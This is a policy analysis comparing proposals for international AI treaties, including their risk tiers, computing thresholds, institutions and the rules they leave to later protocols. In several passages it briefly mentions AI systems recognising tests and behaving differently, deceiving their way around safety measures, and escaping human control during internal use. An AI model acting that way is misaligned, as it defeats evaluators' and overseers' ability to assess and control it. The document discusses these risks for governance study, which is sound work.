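The nuclear figure is useful because engineers can estimate whether a plant meets it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the estimation method to a 1975 American study of reactor safety. Analysts start from an accident such as core damage and work backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. They also work forwards from an initial fault, asking at each point whether the next safety system would hold. Then they assign a probability to each event and combine the probabilities.

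This works when people can list most of the ways a machine might fail. No such list exists for an AI system that can attempt almost any task, and the harm it causes often depends on what users, attackers and defenders do. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the best available method for AI.

Researchers have made some progress since the CIGI paper appeared. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray and colleagues set out a six-step method and applied it to cyberattacks. They divide the risk into scenarios and estimate, for each one, how often someone starts an attack, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm it would do. They take a baseline from historical data, and experts then judge how much a given AI system would raise each number.

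As an invented example, if attackers make 100 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage, the expected annual loss is $10 million. If an AI system raised the attempts to 150 and the success rate to 4 percent, the expected loss would triple to $30 million. A council could compare that increase with a threshold. Analysts could also check the estimate later, because cyberattacks happen every year. If a model predicted ten times the usual damage and no such increase appeared, they would know something was wrong with the model.

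Insurers can check a flood model against records of floods, but nobody can check an estimate of global catastrophe in this way. Jackson and colleagues point out that the AI catastrophes in question have never happened and that near misses are rarely well documented, and waiting for the evidence would defeat the purpose of the estimate.

The assumptions behind an estimate can also matter far more than the data. Most current models treat the steps of a scenario as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified because AI capabilities tend to improve together. An attack with five steps, each with a 10 percent chance of success, succeeds one time in 100,000 if the steps are independent, but one time in ten if a system that can do one step can do them all. So two competent teams could use the same test results and place the same system in different tiers.

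Cass-Beggs and colleagues want experts to produce a reasonable range of risk estimates, with the most conservative ones informing decisions when scientists are uncertain or disagree. They hope this will motivate developers to improve the science, since better evidence could narrow the range and free a safe system from restrictions. But participants in the 2026 workshop suggested that many current methods give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. This is a serious problem for the rule, because if every estimate leaves out the same dangers, even the highest may be too low. Setting a threshold requires an upper bound, which is much harder to produce.

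The rule also depends heavily on which estimates count as "reasonable". A single expert's estimate of a 10 percent chance of catastrophe could move almost any advanced system into tier four if the commission accepted it as part of the range. Governments would therefore care a lot about who sat on the commission, and the technical half of the decision would become political too.

Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. An international commission would reduce that problem, though a government might then push for a high estimate to hold back a competitor's system. The commission would also depend on companies for information about what their systems can do, and on governments for intelligence about terrorists and hostile states. The verification duty might give the commission access to an AI facility, but it seems unlikely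 to make a government share secret intelligence.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite Koessler and colleagues as the source for their tiered approach. But Koessler and colleagues concluded in 2024 that risk estimates were too unreliable to decide high-stakes questions on their own. They recommended relying mainly on capability thresholds, which depend on what a system can do, and using risk thresholds to help set them. The CIGI outline allows this, because the commission may use capability tests as evidence. Tier three might begin, for example, when a system can give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon.

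Capability tests are easier to run than risk estimates, but they also have limits. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that Britain's AI safety institute warned that tests could not certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Participants in the 2026 workshop raised the problem of evaluation awareness, meaning that an AI system may recognise a test and behave differently. This makes a failed test weaker evidence that a model is safe.

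So in 2026 a commission could probably make rough, checkable estimates for some cyberattacks, but it could not credibly defend a figure such as one in 50,000 for loss of control. The July edition of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, still lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a problem researchers need to work on.

The commission could still be useful. Touzet and colleagues argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that even uncertain numbers can show which step of a scenario AI makes easier and where protection would help most, although the results are only as valid as their assumptions. Jackson and colleagues suggest using several models together. Their estimates of a risk's size may differ even when they all rank the same safety measure as the most effective. Such advice could improve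 licensing standards or the laboratory's precautions, but it would not be enough to determine whether a system is above or below a numerical threshold.

### What the protocol itself leaves open

The outline defers the thresholds from the convention to the protocol, and then from the protocol to the council. A state could therefore ratify both the parent convention and the Protocol on AI Safety without knowing which systems it had agreed to give up.

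Other proposals set numerical thresholds, usually for the computing power used in training, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Scholefield and colleagues compare treaty proposals that would start regulating models at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* presents roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, together with demonstrated capabilities well beyond earlier systems, as a workable international reference point.

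With a computing threshold, a government could tell in advance which training runs were covered. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, and a fixed limit becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with less. CIGI's verbal tiers would not go out of date in the same way, but each state would have to trust a future council to interpret "tolerable" and "unacceptable".

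How far a state could trust the council would depend partly on its voting rules, which the outline doesn't include. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want decisions to be globally representative, which might suggest one vote per state, or votes weighted by population. The states with leading AI companies would probably demand a veto. A state could use its veto to keep a dangerous project going if developers were allowed to train a system until the council restricted it, or to stop a competitor if developers needed the council's approval first. Cass-Beggs and colleagues recommend precaution when scientists are uncertain, but they don't address deadlock among governments.

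The sanctions are equally undefined. The paper's summary of the protocol includes applying sanctions among the council's roles, while its appendix refers more loosely to "enforcement actions". The agency and the adjudicator could both recommend measures, but the paper doesn't list any. Cutting off computing power comes closest to a specific sanction, and the paper discusses it as a way to keep dangerous models from people outside the regime. The paper acknowledges that much of the technology for detecting how people use computing power around the world still needs significant research. It also leaves open how to verify and enforce compliance, and how to persuade states to join institutions that would constrain them.

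Nobody has settled who would run the laboratory, either. Cass-Beggs and colleagues ended their 2025 paper on a joint lab by identifying areas for further research. Since then, Cass-Beggs and da Mota have suggested that control of the most powerful AI might be safest with an organisation that includes rival military superpowers. They reason that each power could threaten to retaliate if another tried to seize the system.

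Other researchers would give the job to a smaller group. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the United States and China to back one laboratory together. Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed a project led by the United States and modelled on Intelsat, the international venture that built the first global communications satellite network. Countries outside the project would share in the benefits. The proposal's main appeal is feasibility, but an American-led project would be hard to reconcile with the protocol's principle that a globally representative process should decide on risks to everyone, as would a laboratory run by two powers.

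The laboratory's location also matters, because it would hold the most dangerous AI systems that anyone could legally build, and the host country's police or army could seize them. The other parties would presumably want safeguards, such as spreading the computers across several countries or giving each major power the ability to shut them down. The outline specifies neither a host country nor any such safeguard.

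## How do other institutes divide duties between the first treaty and later ones?

CIGI's outline begins with principles and leaves nearly every duty to protocols. Some other institutes would set up an institution first and add binding rules once it is running, while others would begin with specific duties, such as testing AI systems before release. Their proposals range from a one-page submission to a 90-page report, and few come close to a treaty text.

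### Principles first

The World Federalist Movement, which campaigns for stronger global institutions, sent the shortest proposal to the United Nations in 2024. Governments were then negotiating the Pact for the Future, a broad political declaration on international cooperation. The movement's working group on AI wanted the Pact to set out a process for creating a global framework for AI. Governments and other interested groups would hold a world conference as early as possible in 2025, and states would then appoint negotiators for a UN framework convention on AI.

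The submission deals only with procedure. It suggests no objective, duties or permanent body, so the negotiators would decide the whole content of the treaty. It names two treaties to learn from, the climate convention and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but these work very differently. The law of the sea convention took nine years to negotiate and has 320 articles. It limits territorial waters to twelve nautical miles, regulates deep-seabed mining and requires parties to accept a binding procedure for many of their disputes. A government could therefore support the World Federalist Movement's request while expecting either a short statement of principles or a treaty that settles almost everything.

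The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance in 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Neither has a mandate to write a treaty, and governments did not appoint negotiators.

Maral Niazi's proposal for a Universal Convention on AI for Humanity starts from human values. CIGI published it in 2024, the same year as its framework convention paper. Niazi is a doctoral student at the Balsillie School of International Affairs and a former research fellow at CIGI, according to Policy Options. Few governments would object to human values in general terms, which makes them a convenient basis for a universal treaty. But values only guide interpretation until someone turns them into duties that a state could breach.

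In May 2025 a panel of experts also recommended a UN convention, but only for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The panel worked for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of the Assembly's former presidents. David Wood, blogging as dw2, compares the Council to Britain's House of Lords in *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025). The Council can advise governments but cannot open treaty negotiations. Jerome Glenn, head of the futures research organisation the Millennium Project, chaired the panel. Its members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). José Jaime Villalobos, who co-wrote *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, was also a member.

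The panel wants the General Assembly to hold a session on AGI. In slides from November 2025, The Millennium Project (2025) lists four things for the Assembly to agree on: an observatory to track progress towards AGI and warn governments early, a system for certifying AGI as secure and trustworthy, a framework convention, and a feasibility study for a UN agency. The convention would "establish shared objectives and flexible protocols" to manage the risks and share the benefits.

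CIGI divides the work in roughly the same way. But the panel lists the observatory and the certification system separately from the convention, so states could presumably set them up before anyone had ratified it. The observatory would not need a treaty, since the General Assembly can create an advisory body by resolution. The negotiators of a first protocol would then have a source of technical advice, which CIGI's plan doesn't give them.

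Certification would be harder because the panel wants it to verify that a system shares human values and doesn't deceive people, and no existing test can establish either with much confidence. A certificate also has little effect unless governments refuse systems that lack one, which would require national laws or a treaty obligation. The agency is even further off, because the panel asks only for a feasibility study.

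Limiting the convention to AGI could also leave out extremely dangerous specialised systems. The panel defines AGI as AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a broad range of tasks, which would exclude a model that designs pathogens and does little else. A company could argue that its newest system was not quite general enough to count. CIGI's safety protocol avoids both problems by sorting systems by risk, but it depends on estimates that nobody can yet make reliably.

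### Institution first

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) contains a much fuller plan, which starts with a UN body. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent and from universities in several countries.

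The World Internet Conference argues that UN bodies already do much of the relevant work but need better coordination. UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, promotes ethical norms for AI. The International Telecommunication Union works on technical standards, and the Human Rights Council deals with privacy and digital rights. The conference proposes bringing these activities under a common agenda. It also suggests that states explore a global platform for AI safety and governance, which would have a mandate from the General Assembly and build on the UN's existing digital technology office.

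The platform would coordinate, host discussions, set standards and have whatever authority it needed for implementation and oversight. Duties for states would come last, so a state would owe nothing new at the start. The platform "could gradually establish the compliance obligations of member states" through instruments such as international conventions, and a footnote gives the climate convention as an example. CIGI would reverse this order, with a treaty first and most of the institutions later.

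The plan's main weakness is that the platform would get its authority from the General Assembly. The Assembly can create and fund a body and ask it to write standards. But its resolutions on a subject like this are only recommendations, so it could not oblige a state to follow the standards or admit inspectors. Until a convention was in force, the platform could oversee only the states that volunteered.

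Most of the institutions that the World Internet Conference holds up as models got their powers by treaty. The Chicago Convention of 1944, for instance, created the International Civil Aviation Organization. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is an exception. Two UN agencies set it up in 1988, four years before the climate convention, and its first assessment was available to the treaty's negotiators. But it assesses science and has no power over governments. Its history is a good argument for setting up a scientific body before a treaty, but a much weaker argument that a body without a treaty could enforce rules.

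In an appendix, the World Internet Conference lists 25 mechanisms that a global system might include. Some, such as development funds and long-term training for poorer countries, would need only willing governments and money. Others would be very demanding. Companies and research institutes would have to carry out standard risk assessments and share information. In an emergency, several countries together might suspend risky experiments, halt a model's deployment or freeze financial flows. The conference doesn't sort the mechanisms by whether they need a treaty, although this would largely determine how soon each could begin.

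The appendix also pairs each mechanism with an international precedent, and some of the precedents are much weaker than the proposals. The precedent for emergency powers is the World Health Organization's Emergency Committee, which meets when a disease threatens to spread across borders. The committee advises the organisation's director-general, who can issue recommendations that governments are free to ignore. A power to halt another country's AI model would go far beyond issuing recommendations.

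In the meantime, the World Internet Conference proposes talks at different levels for different risks. Experts would discuss routine risks, professional organisations would join for risks to a particular sector, and senior government leaders would take part if a risk might be systemic. Unlike CIGI's tiers, these levels don't determine who may build a system.

A platform under the General Assembly would represent every UN member and could start work without waiting for ratifications. But the plan criticises export controls, "technological blockades" and exclusive groups of rule-making countries. Much of this is recognisable as criticism of American policy, which probably wouldn't help to win American support.

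The first treaty could also establish an institution. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes a regulator for AGI under UN auspices, modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such an organisation could have authority over its members from the start, because they would have consented to it. But members would first have to settle the questions that CIGI hoped to postpone, such as votes, vetoes and inspections. *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (Bayer, 2025) would have the European Union lead instead of the UN, and would give the organisation a narrower core mission of preventing catastrophes.

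### Specific duties first

A third option is to agree on a few concrete measures and leave the rest of AI policy alone. *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a report from the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks along these lines. Its principal author was Sundeep Waslekar, the group's president. The compact would deal with four dangers: AI-driven cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation of people, and loss of human control over autonomous systems.

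The compact is more specific about these dangers than the CIGI convention. It would identify the most powerful models mainly by the computing power used to train them, with a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) considers the same range workable if governments review it regularly. The upper end is ten times the lower end, so a treaty would need a single number, or a rule for choosing one, to settle whether a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations counts.

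Developers would test these models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. However, a duty to test doesn't by itself require a model to pass, and it applies rather late. A company could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months without releasing it, and the system might escape human control during that time. CIGI's suggested prohibition would apply earlier because it covers development as well as use. But governments already accept the idea of testing before release. An American executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. A binding duty would go well beyond that order, which rejects mandatory licensing.

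Companies would also report serious incidents within about 72 hours. GCSP suggests that the definition of an incident could include the theft of model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failures of biological safeguards, deception that gets around safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits and a significant loss of control. Most of these are fairly clear, but behaviour outside intended limits is much less so, because AI systems make small mistakes all the time. Without some test of seriousness, recipients would get far too many reports to read.

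These measures belong to a larger scheme with five parts, as Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) explains:

- An international accord would define unacceptable uses of AI.
- A risk protocol would set common standards for identifying and managing the most serious risks.
- An incident exchange would collect reports of safety failures, near misses and newly discovered vulnerabilities.
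- A multilateral insurance facility would give developers a financial reason to be careful, since insurers would demand rigorous safety standards before covering a high-risk system.
- A "two-key" system would require both the developer and an independent overseer to approve the release of the most dangerous scientific models.

The Strategic Foresight Group wants all five parts of its proposal to operate as one system, with shared definitions and compatible standards. The accord and the risk protocol therefore don't seem to be a parent convention and its follow-up, despite the word "protocol". This design would leave less to a second negotiation than CIGI's plan does, but governments would have to agree on who holds the second key and who backs the insurance. Insurers would also struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened.

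The compact's scope is somewhat uncertain. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* describes safeguards against two ultimate dangers, weapons of mass destruction and irreversible loss of control, while GCSP refers to four. The most likely explanation is that the compact's bans would focus on those two, while the wider system would monitor all four. Governments would probably find bans limited to those two easier to accept, because many conduct cyber operations and influence campaigns themselves.

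### Is the compact binding?

The compact appears to be a political agreement, at least at first. The Strategic Foresight Group's executive summary describes shared mechanisms and common principles but doesn't call the compact a treaty or mention ratification. At the July 2026 launch in Geneva, the director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) called the proposal "a rather light form of regulation", according to ICT4Peace, a foundation that co-hosted the event. GCSP describes the measures as "interoperable instruments, nothing more" and points out that other industries adopted similar reporting windows without waiting for treaties.

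There is a little evidence that the group is proposing a treaty. The words "accord" and "protocol" often refer to treaties, and the Free Press Journal reports that the group recommends "mandatory" reporting of incidents. But national law can require companies to report incidents without any treaty obliging the state to keep that law. If a later government repealed it, other countries could complain about a broken political promise, but they would have no legal claim.

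Much of the compact's force would come from what the Strategic Foresight Group calls demand-side governance. Without waiting for a treaty to enter into force, countries that import AI would set conditions for its use in their own markets, such as certification, risk assessments, insurance and rules on what public bodies may buy. If enough large markets did this together, developers would have a commercial reason to comply even if their home governments had joined no agreement. The group's examples of countries with this leverage include Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

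This idea is useful, especially for countries with little say over how companies develop AI. But because it works through sales, it would do little about a model that a company kept for its own use, or one whose weights anyone could download for free. The Strategic Foresight Group mentions open-weight releases as a reason why regulating developers isn't enough, but these releases weaken control by importing countries too. A small country acting alone would also risk losing access to the best models while the developer carried on as before.

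### A draft built on human rights

The Munich Convention also contains specific rules, but it covers a much wider range of harms. It came out of a July 2024 summit of more than fifty experts. The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence's *Munich Convention on AI, Data and Human Rights* (2024) describes a draft that defines key terms, prohibits certain uses of AI and identifies areas of life that are crucial for human rights. Kriebitz and Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems*, also want people to have the right to opt out of AI, have their data forgotten, seek explanations and obtain remedies.

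The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence says the draft is meant to start a debate and does not establish a binding framework. Kriebitz and Corrigan say a binding framework is urgently needed. Stellenbosch University, which hosted a later discussion of the draft, describes the aim as an "enforceable global standard". These statements are compatible because the draft's supporters hope that states will turn it into a treaty.

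Human rights law also developed in two steps. The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a non-binding statement, and two treaties, the 1966 covenants, turned most of its contents into legal duties. Later treaties made particular rights more concrete. For example, the Convention against Torture expanded one short article of the Declaration. The Munich draft assumes the principles already exist, so the next treaty can contain rules, whereas Cass-Beggs and colleagues think states need to agree on principles for AI first.

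How much the bans would demand depends on whether they protect absolute or relative rights, a distinction that Kriebitz and Corrigan explain. A state may not suspend an absolute right, such as the right not to be tortured, even in an emergency. It may restrict a relative right by law if the restriction is proportionate and serves a legitimate aim such as national security. If a treaty prohibited AI systems that track people's movements through a city, but the ban protected only a relative right, many governments would probably keep their systems and cite public safety.

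Even a treaty with detailed duties may leave enforcement for later. The UN adopted its convention on discrimination against women in 1979, but did not adopt a protocol letting individuals bring complaints to the convention's committee until 1999. An AI treaty could easily do the same, setting out clear rights without giving an international body the power to hear complaints from people whose rights a government had violated.

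The drafters' route also looks slow. They planned to take the convention to the UN Human Rights Council in 2025. As evidence of the Council's influence, Kriebitz and Corrigan cite its endorsement of principles on business and human rights and its recognition of a right to a healthy environment, but neither text is a treaty. The Council opened talks on a binding treaty about business and human rights in 2014, and more than a decade later those talks had not produced one.

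Human rights treaties are also poorly suited to the risks that most worry CIGI. They mainly oblige a state to protect people under its own jurisdiction, while an uncontrollable AI system could harm people everywhere. The Munich draft would do more about everyday harms, such as biased decisions and misuse of data, than any of the other proposals. MIRI's draft agreement is the closest equivalent for global catastrophes, and it also puts its main duties in the first text.

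### What difference the order makes

If hackers stole a powerful model's weights from a company when each proposal had reached only its first stage, the proposals would lead to different responses. Under the CIGI convention, the company's home government could keep quiet, because no principle obliges it to tell anyone. The World Internet Conference's platform could ask for information and pass it on, but it could not require anyone to provide it. The expert panel's observatory could warn other governments if it found out in time. Under the Strategic Foresight Group's compact, the company would have about 72 hours to report the theft. The Munich draft would probably matter only if the theft led to a violation of someone's rights, for instance by exposing personal data.

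The compact works best here because it was drafted with this kind of incident in mind. For a problem that nobody anticipated, CIGI's convention or a UN platform might work better, since either would give governments a place to raise it. The compact's scope is narrow, so governments could end up arguing about whether it covered the problem at all.

The proposals can also fail in different ways. States may adopt principles and then never agree on a protocol. A new institution may spend years writing standards while governments refuse to give it any power over them. Specific duties are the most useful if the right countries accept them, but the countries with the most to lose can see what they would give up and may refuse to sign.

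Governments could combine the approaches. For example, a UN platform could host the negotiations for CIGI's convention, and importing countries could require incident reports in the meantime. The table compares the main proposals as they stand.

| Proposal | Scope | Up-front duties | First bodies | Deferred matters | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention, Cass-Beggs and colleagues | AI's benefits, global risks and legitimate decisions | Little beyond taking part in talks | Conference of the Parties | Nine possible protocols, including the safety protocol and its five bodies | Outline |
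| UN framework convention on AI, World Federalist Movement | AI in general | None proposed | World conference, then treaty negotiators | The treaty's entire content | One-page request |
| UN framework convention on AGI, The Millennium Project | AGI only | Shared objectives | Observatory and certification system, both separate from the convention | Flexible protocols, and a UN agency after a feasibility study | Recommendations |
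| UN platform, World Internet Conference | Most of AI safety and governance | None until states adopt conventions | Platform with a General Assembly mandate | Compliance duties for states | Policy report with 25 mechanisms |
| Global compact, Strategic Foresight Group | Four extreme risks | Testing before release and incident reports within about 72 hours, apparently as political commitments | Incident exchange and insurance facility | An exact computing threshold, and any binding treaty | Policy report with specific measures |
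| Munich Convention, Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence | Human rights in the use of AI and data | Bans on certain uses and protection of individual rights, if states adopt the text | Existing Human Rights Council as the forum | Revision and adoption by states | Draft convention |

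## How much should the first treaty settle?

CIGI's parent convention would require little of governments beyond taking part in talks, while MIRI's draft agreement would give them 120 days to register every large cluster of AI chips. Villalobos and Maas set out most of the good arguments for each approach and recommend something in between.

### The case for leaving the rules until later

Governments that disagree about what to do can often agree that they face a common problem and should keep meeting about it. Villalobos and Maas think this is roughly true of AI. They expect the United States and its allies to focus on the safety of AI models without being so strict that they lose their lead, and many poorer countries to care more about sharing the benefits. A general convention could include a vague duty on each subject and leave disputes over details to the protocols.

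It could also protect weaker countries. Villalobos and Maas quote the legal scholar Timothy Meyer, who argues that such arrangements can limit how freely states pick new negotiating partners for each issue. A country that joined early would have a right to take part in later talks on issues it cared about.

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states negotiated during the Cold War, has been cited as a precedent for bridging a political divide. But it offers only partial support for a vague first treaty, because the negotiators adopted three protocols of specific rules along with the convention's general text, and a state had to accept at least two of them to join.

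States may also write better rules for a changing technology if they wait. A technology is easiest to change when it is new, but at that stage nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology*. Nobody in 1900 could have written sensible rules on car exhaust, and by the time scientists understood the damage, people had built cities around cars.

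Villalobos and Maas use the dilemma to support deferral. States don't yet know how capable AI systems will become or which safeguards will work, so a protocol written in a few years could be much better than a rule written now. But the other part of the dilemma is that control gets harder in the meantime, which is a reason not to wait.

For AI, this could happen quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP training run with one a hundredth the size, at 10²² FLOP. Inspectors would then have to find and watch much smaller collections of chips. Eventually, consumer computers might be enough, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

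The same estimate is a good reason not to put a fixed number in a treaty that is hard to change. Villalobos and Maas warn that a single detailed treaty could lock in the law on AI for decades, because multilateral treaties are so difficult to amend. Governments that negotiated the text in a hurry might be stuck with their worst compromises.

A treaty can create a duty and let another body adjust the numbers. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil for the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review a computing threshold. They also cite Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who want revisions as often as every couple of months. No protocol that needs ratification could keep up with that pace. Rapid change is therefore a strong reason to delegate technical details, but a fairly weak reason to leave the underlying duty to a protocol.

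The remaining argument for a general convention is that it could prevent rival blocs. Villalobos and Maas imagine a treaty on model safety among the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and South Korea. China might then lead another for the countries left out, with strong duties to share benefits and strict rules on risk. The two treaties could impose incompatible rules, and governments could choose whichever suited them. A convention open to all countries would put these subjects into one set of negotiations.

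Protocols can divide states too, as Villalobos and Maas acknowledge in a footnote. If one group ratified only a safety protocol and the other only a protocol on benefits, each with its own reservations, the convention would still contain two blocs. That would probably be better than two unconnected treaties, since everyone would attend the same Conference, but the states would not have much of a common regime.

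### The case for early detail

A general duty normally sets only a minimum. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, for instance, lists tax and price policies among the measures that parties may use to reduce demand, and leaves them free to do more. Supporters of deferral can therefore argue that a vague AI convention would not hold back an ambitious government.

Villalobos and Maas warn that some governments will do only the minimum that the treaty's wording requires. They cite research by Isak Stoddard and colleagues, which suggests that the climate convention's lack of concrete obligations was at least partly responsible for the delay in cutting emissions. This is hard to prove, because governments that were reluctant to cut emissions might have refused to join a stricter treaty.

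Governments may also do the bare minimum under a specific duty, but that minimum still achieves something. A government that reluctantly obeys a rule on testing AI models still gets the models tested, whereas under a duty to "promote safe AI" it might only publish a brochure.

Villalobos and Maas fear that a vague treaty might even make things worse by creating the illusion of comprehensive regulation and crowding out better ideas. The usual reply is that a weak agreement is better than none, because its Conference or a network of national officials can gradually fill the gaps. Who is right depends on what governments would otherwise have done. A weak convention does little harm if they would have agreed on nothing, but it could do a lot if a narrower treaty with real duties was possible.

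The harm could also arrive before the protocols do. Villalobos and Maas note that past protocols have often taken many years, and that the global risks from AI may be more immediate than those from climate change, or harder to repair. A late climate protocol can still limit further warming, but a protocol on loss of control might be useless if people had already lost control.

To reduce the risk that harm arrives before a safety protocol is agreed, Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose negotiating the protocol at the same time as the convention. Defenders of deferral can add that a detailed treaty is also slow, so harm might arrive before it too. The two approaches should be compared by how soon the first specific duty binds the countries developing the most powerful systems. If a convention took two years and its safety protocol another eight, a detailed treaty that took six years would bind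 those countries sooner.

Matz-Lück's argument is the most awkward one for CIGI. As Villalobos and Maas report it, the need for a framework convention is itself a sign of political stalemate, because governments that agreed on the rules could write them down straight away. The disagreement that led them to choose a general text will remain when they turn to the protocols, so those negotiations are likely to be long and difficult. Villalobos and Maas suggest that this might also explain why most framework conventions lack strong means of implementation, whereas separate treaties on dangers such as weapons of mass destruction tend to be much more specific.

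One reply is that stalemates have different causes. Sometimes governments disagree because nobody knows the facts, and better evidence can help. But more research would do little when their interests conflict, such as when each wants the others to stop first.

A stalemate would also obstruct a detailed treaty, probably more than a general one, so Matz-Lück's argument doesn't establish that states should start with the details. But it suggests that they shouldn't count on protocols to supply those later, which is a serious problem for a proposal that leaves almost everything to protocols.

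It seems sensible, then, to defer questions that states can't answer yet, such as which capability tests to use, and to settle early the ones that will become harder to agree on. Cass-Beggs and colleagues reason this way about sharing AI's benefits. Verification may also be easier to settle early, because a government without a hidden data centre can accept inspectors much more easily than one that has spent billions on building one. Scher and colleagues think that large secret AI facilities run by governments probably don't exist today, but that this could change as governments recognise what superintelligence would mean for their power.

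### The hybrid answer

Villalobos and Maas prefer a hybrid convention, with detailed duties where governments already agree and general commitments elsewhere. They also recommend several design features to avoid the usual weaknesses of framework conventions, and CIGI's parent convention includes part of one.

Villalobos and Maas suggest that the first treaty could set specific duties where states agree, such as bans on highly advanced systems that can make longer-range plans, that might be misaligned (pursuing goals their developers didn't intend), or that people could easily misuse on a wide scale. They think a growing number of governments and experts believe some types or uses of AI should be off limits. They also point to UN General Assembly resolutions in which states supported "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI.

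A government's support for those adjectives is weak evidence that it would support a ban. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace observe in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that many international declarations use the same high-minded words while national rules diverge. China and Russia, for example, accepted a UNESCO recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance, but it is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism.

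The suggested bans would also be difficult to word. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that AI models were completing increasingly long tasks, especially in software engineering. A ban on systems capable of longer-range planning might now cover ordinary commercial products, which would make governments much less likely to accept it.

More modest duties have a better chance. Scholefield and colleagues list some that governments could introduce fairly soon:

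- audits of AI developers' security and internal governance, as in other high-risk industries
- a rule that cloud computing companies must identify their customers and report on their use of computing power
- a duty on companies to report harm caused by AI

A hybrid convention could begin with these, and every party would have to accept them along with the general terms. CIGI's parent convention contains nothing similar.

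Villalobos and Maas want an international institution, new or existing, to be able to check compliance from the start. If governments won't accept a full verification system, they say the convention should at least set up a basic one that the Conference of the Parties can develop, possibly without a protocol. For instance, parties might begin by filing yearly reports, and the Conference might later add reviews by outside experts. The convention would have to give the Conference this power clearly, or a government could object that it had never agreed to the reviews.

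Cass-Beggs and colleagues leave verification to the safety protocol. Their parent convention would need some specific duties before an inspector had anything to check.

Most framework conventions are unclear about what their protocols should cover. Villalobos and Maas would have the convention name protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps within set periods, while leaving room for others on unforeseen problems.

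The CIGI draft comes closest to committing parties to further negotiations. It names nine possible topics, but it doesn't require parties to negotiate any of them and sets no dates. Negotiators could fix this by adding one sentence, for example one requiring parties to begin talks on an AI safety protocol within six months and finish within two years.

Even so, a deadline can't make governments agree. A party that refused to attend would clearly be in breach, but one that attended every session and rejected every text might not be. Villalobos and Maas don't suggest a penalty for missing the date. A temporary rule could apply until the protocol was in force, so that a government couldn't avoid all restrictions by stalling, but the governments most likely to stall would probably oppose that rule too.

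A convention could make access to other parties' markets depend on following international standards for managing AI risks. It could also reserve certain benefits of AI for states that keep their promises, much as the nuclear non-proliferation regime links help with civilian nuclear energy to safeguards against making weapons.

Villalobos and Maas support this with research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found in 2022 that international treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects. According to Scholefield and colleagues' summary, treaties worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and contained enforcement mechanisms. This is encouraging, but adding a trade clause to a safety treaty does not make it a trade treaty. A government that breaks a trade treaty risks losing the trade it joined for, while one that breaks an AI treaty might decide that a military advantage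 is worth more than the lost sales.

The CIGI convention offers no reward for compliance. Unless negotiators linked its protocols, a country could join those on the benefits of AI and decline those that set safety rules.

### Two treaties that start with the details

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would put most of its duties in the first text. Developers of models above a computing threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, security and governance. Public bodies would carry out some of the tests during development, with access to a model's inner workings. If government AI safety institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make sure development paused. Unlike CIGI's safety protocol, the treaty would make no exemption for an international laboratory.

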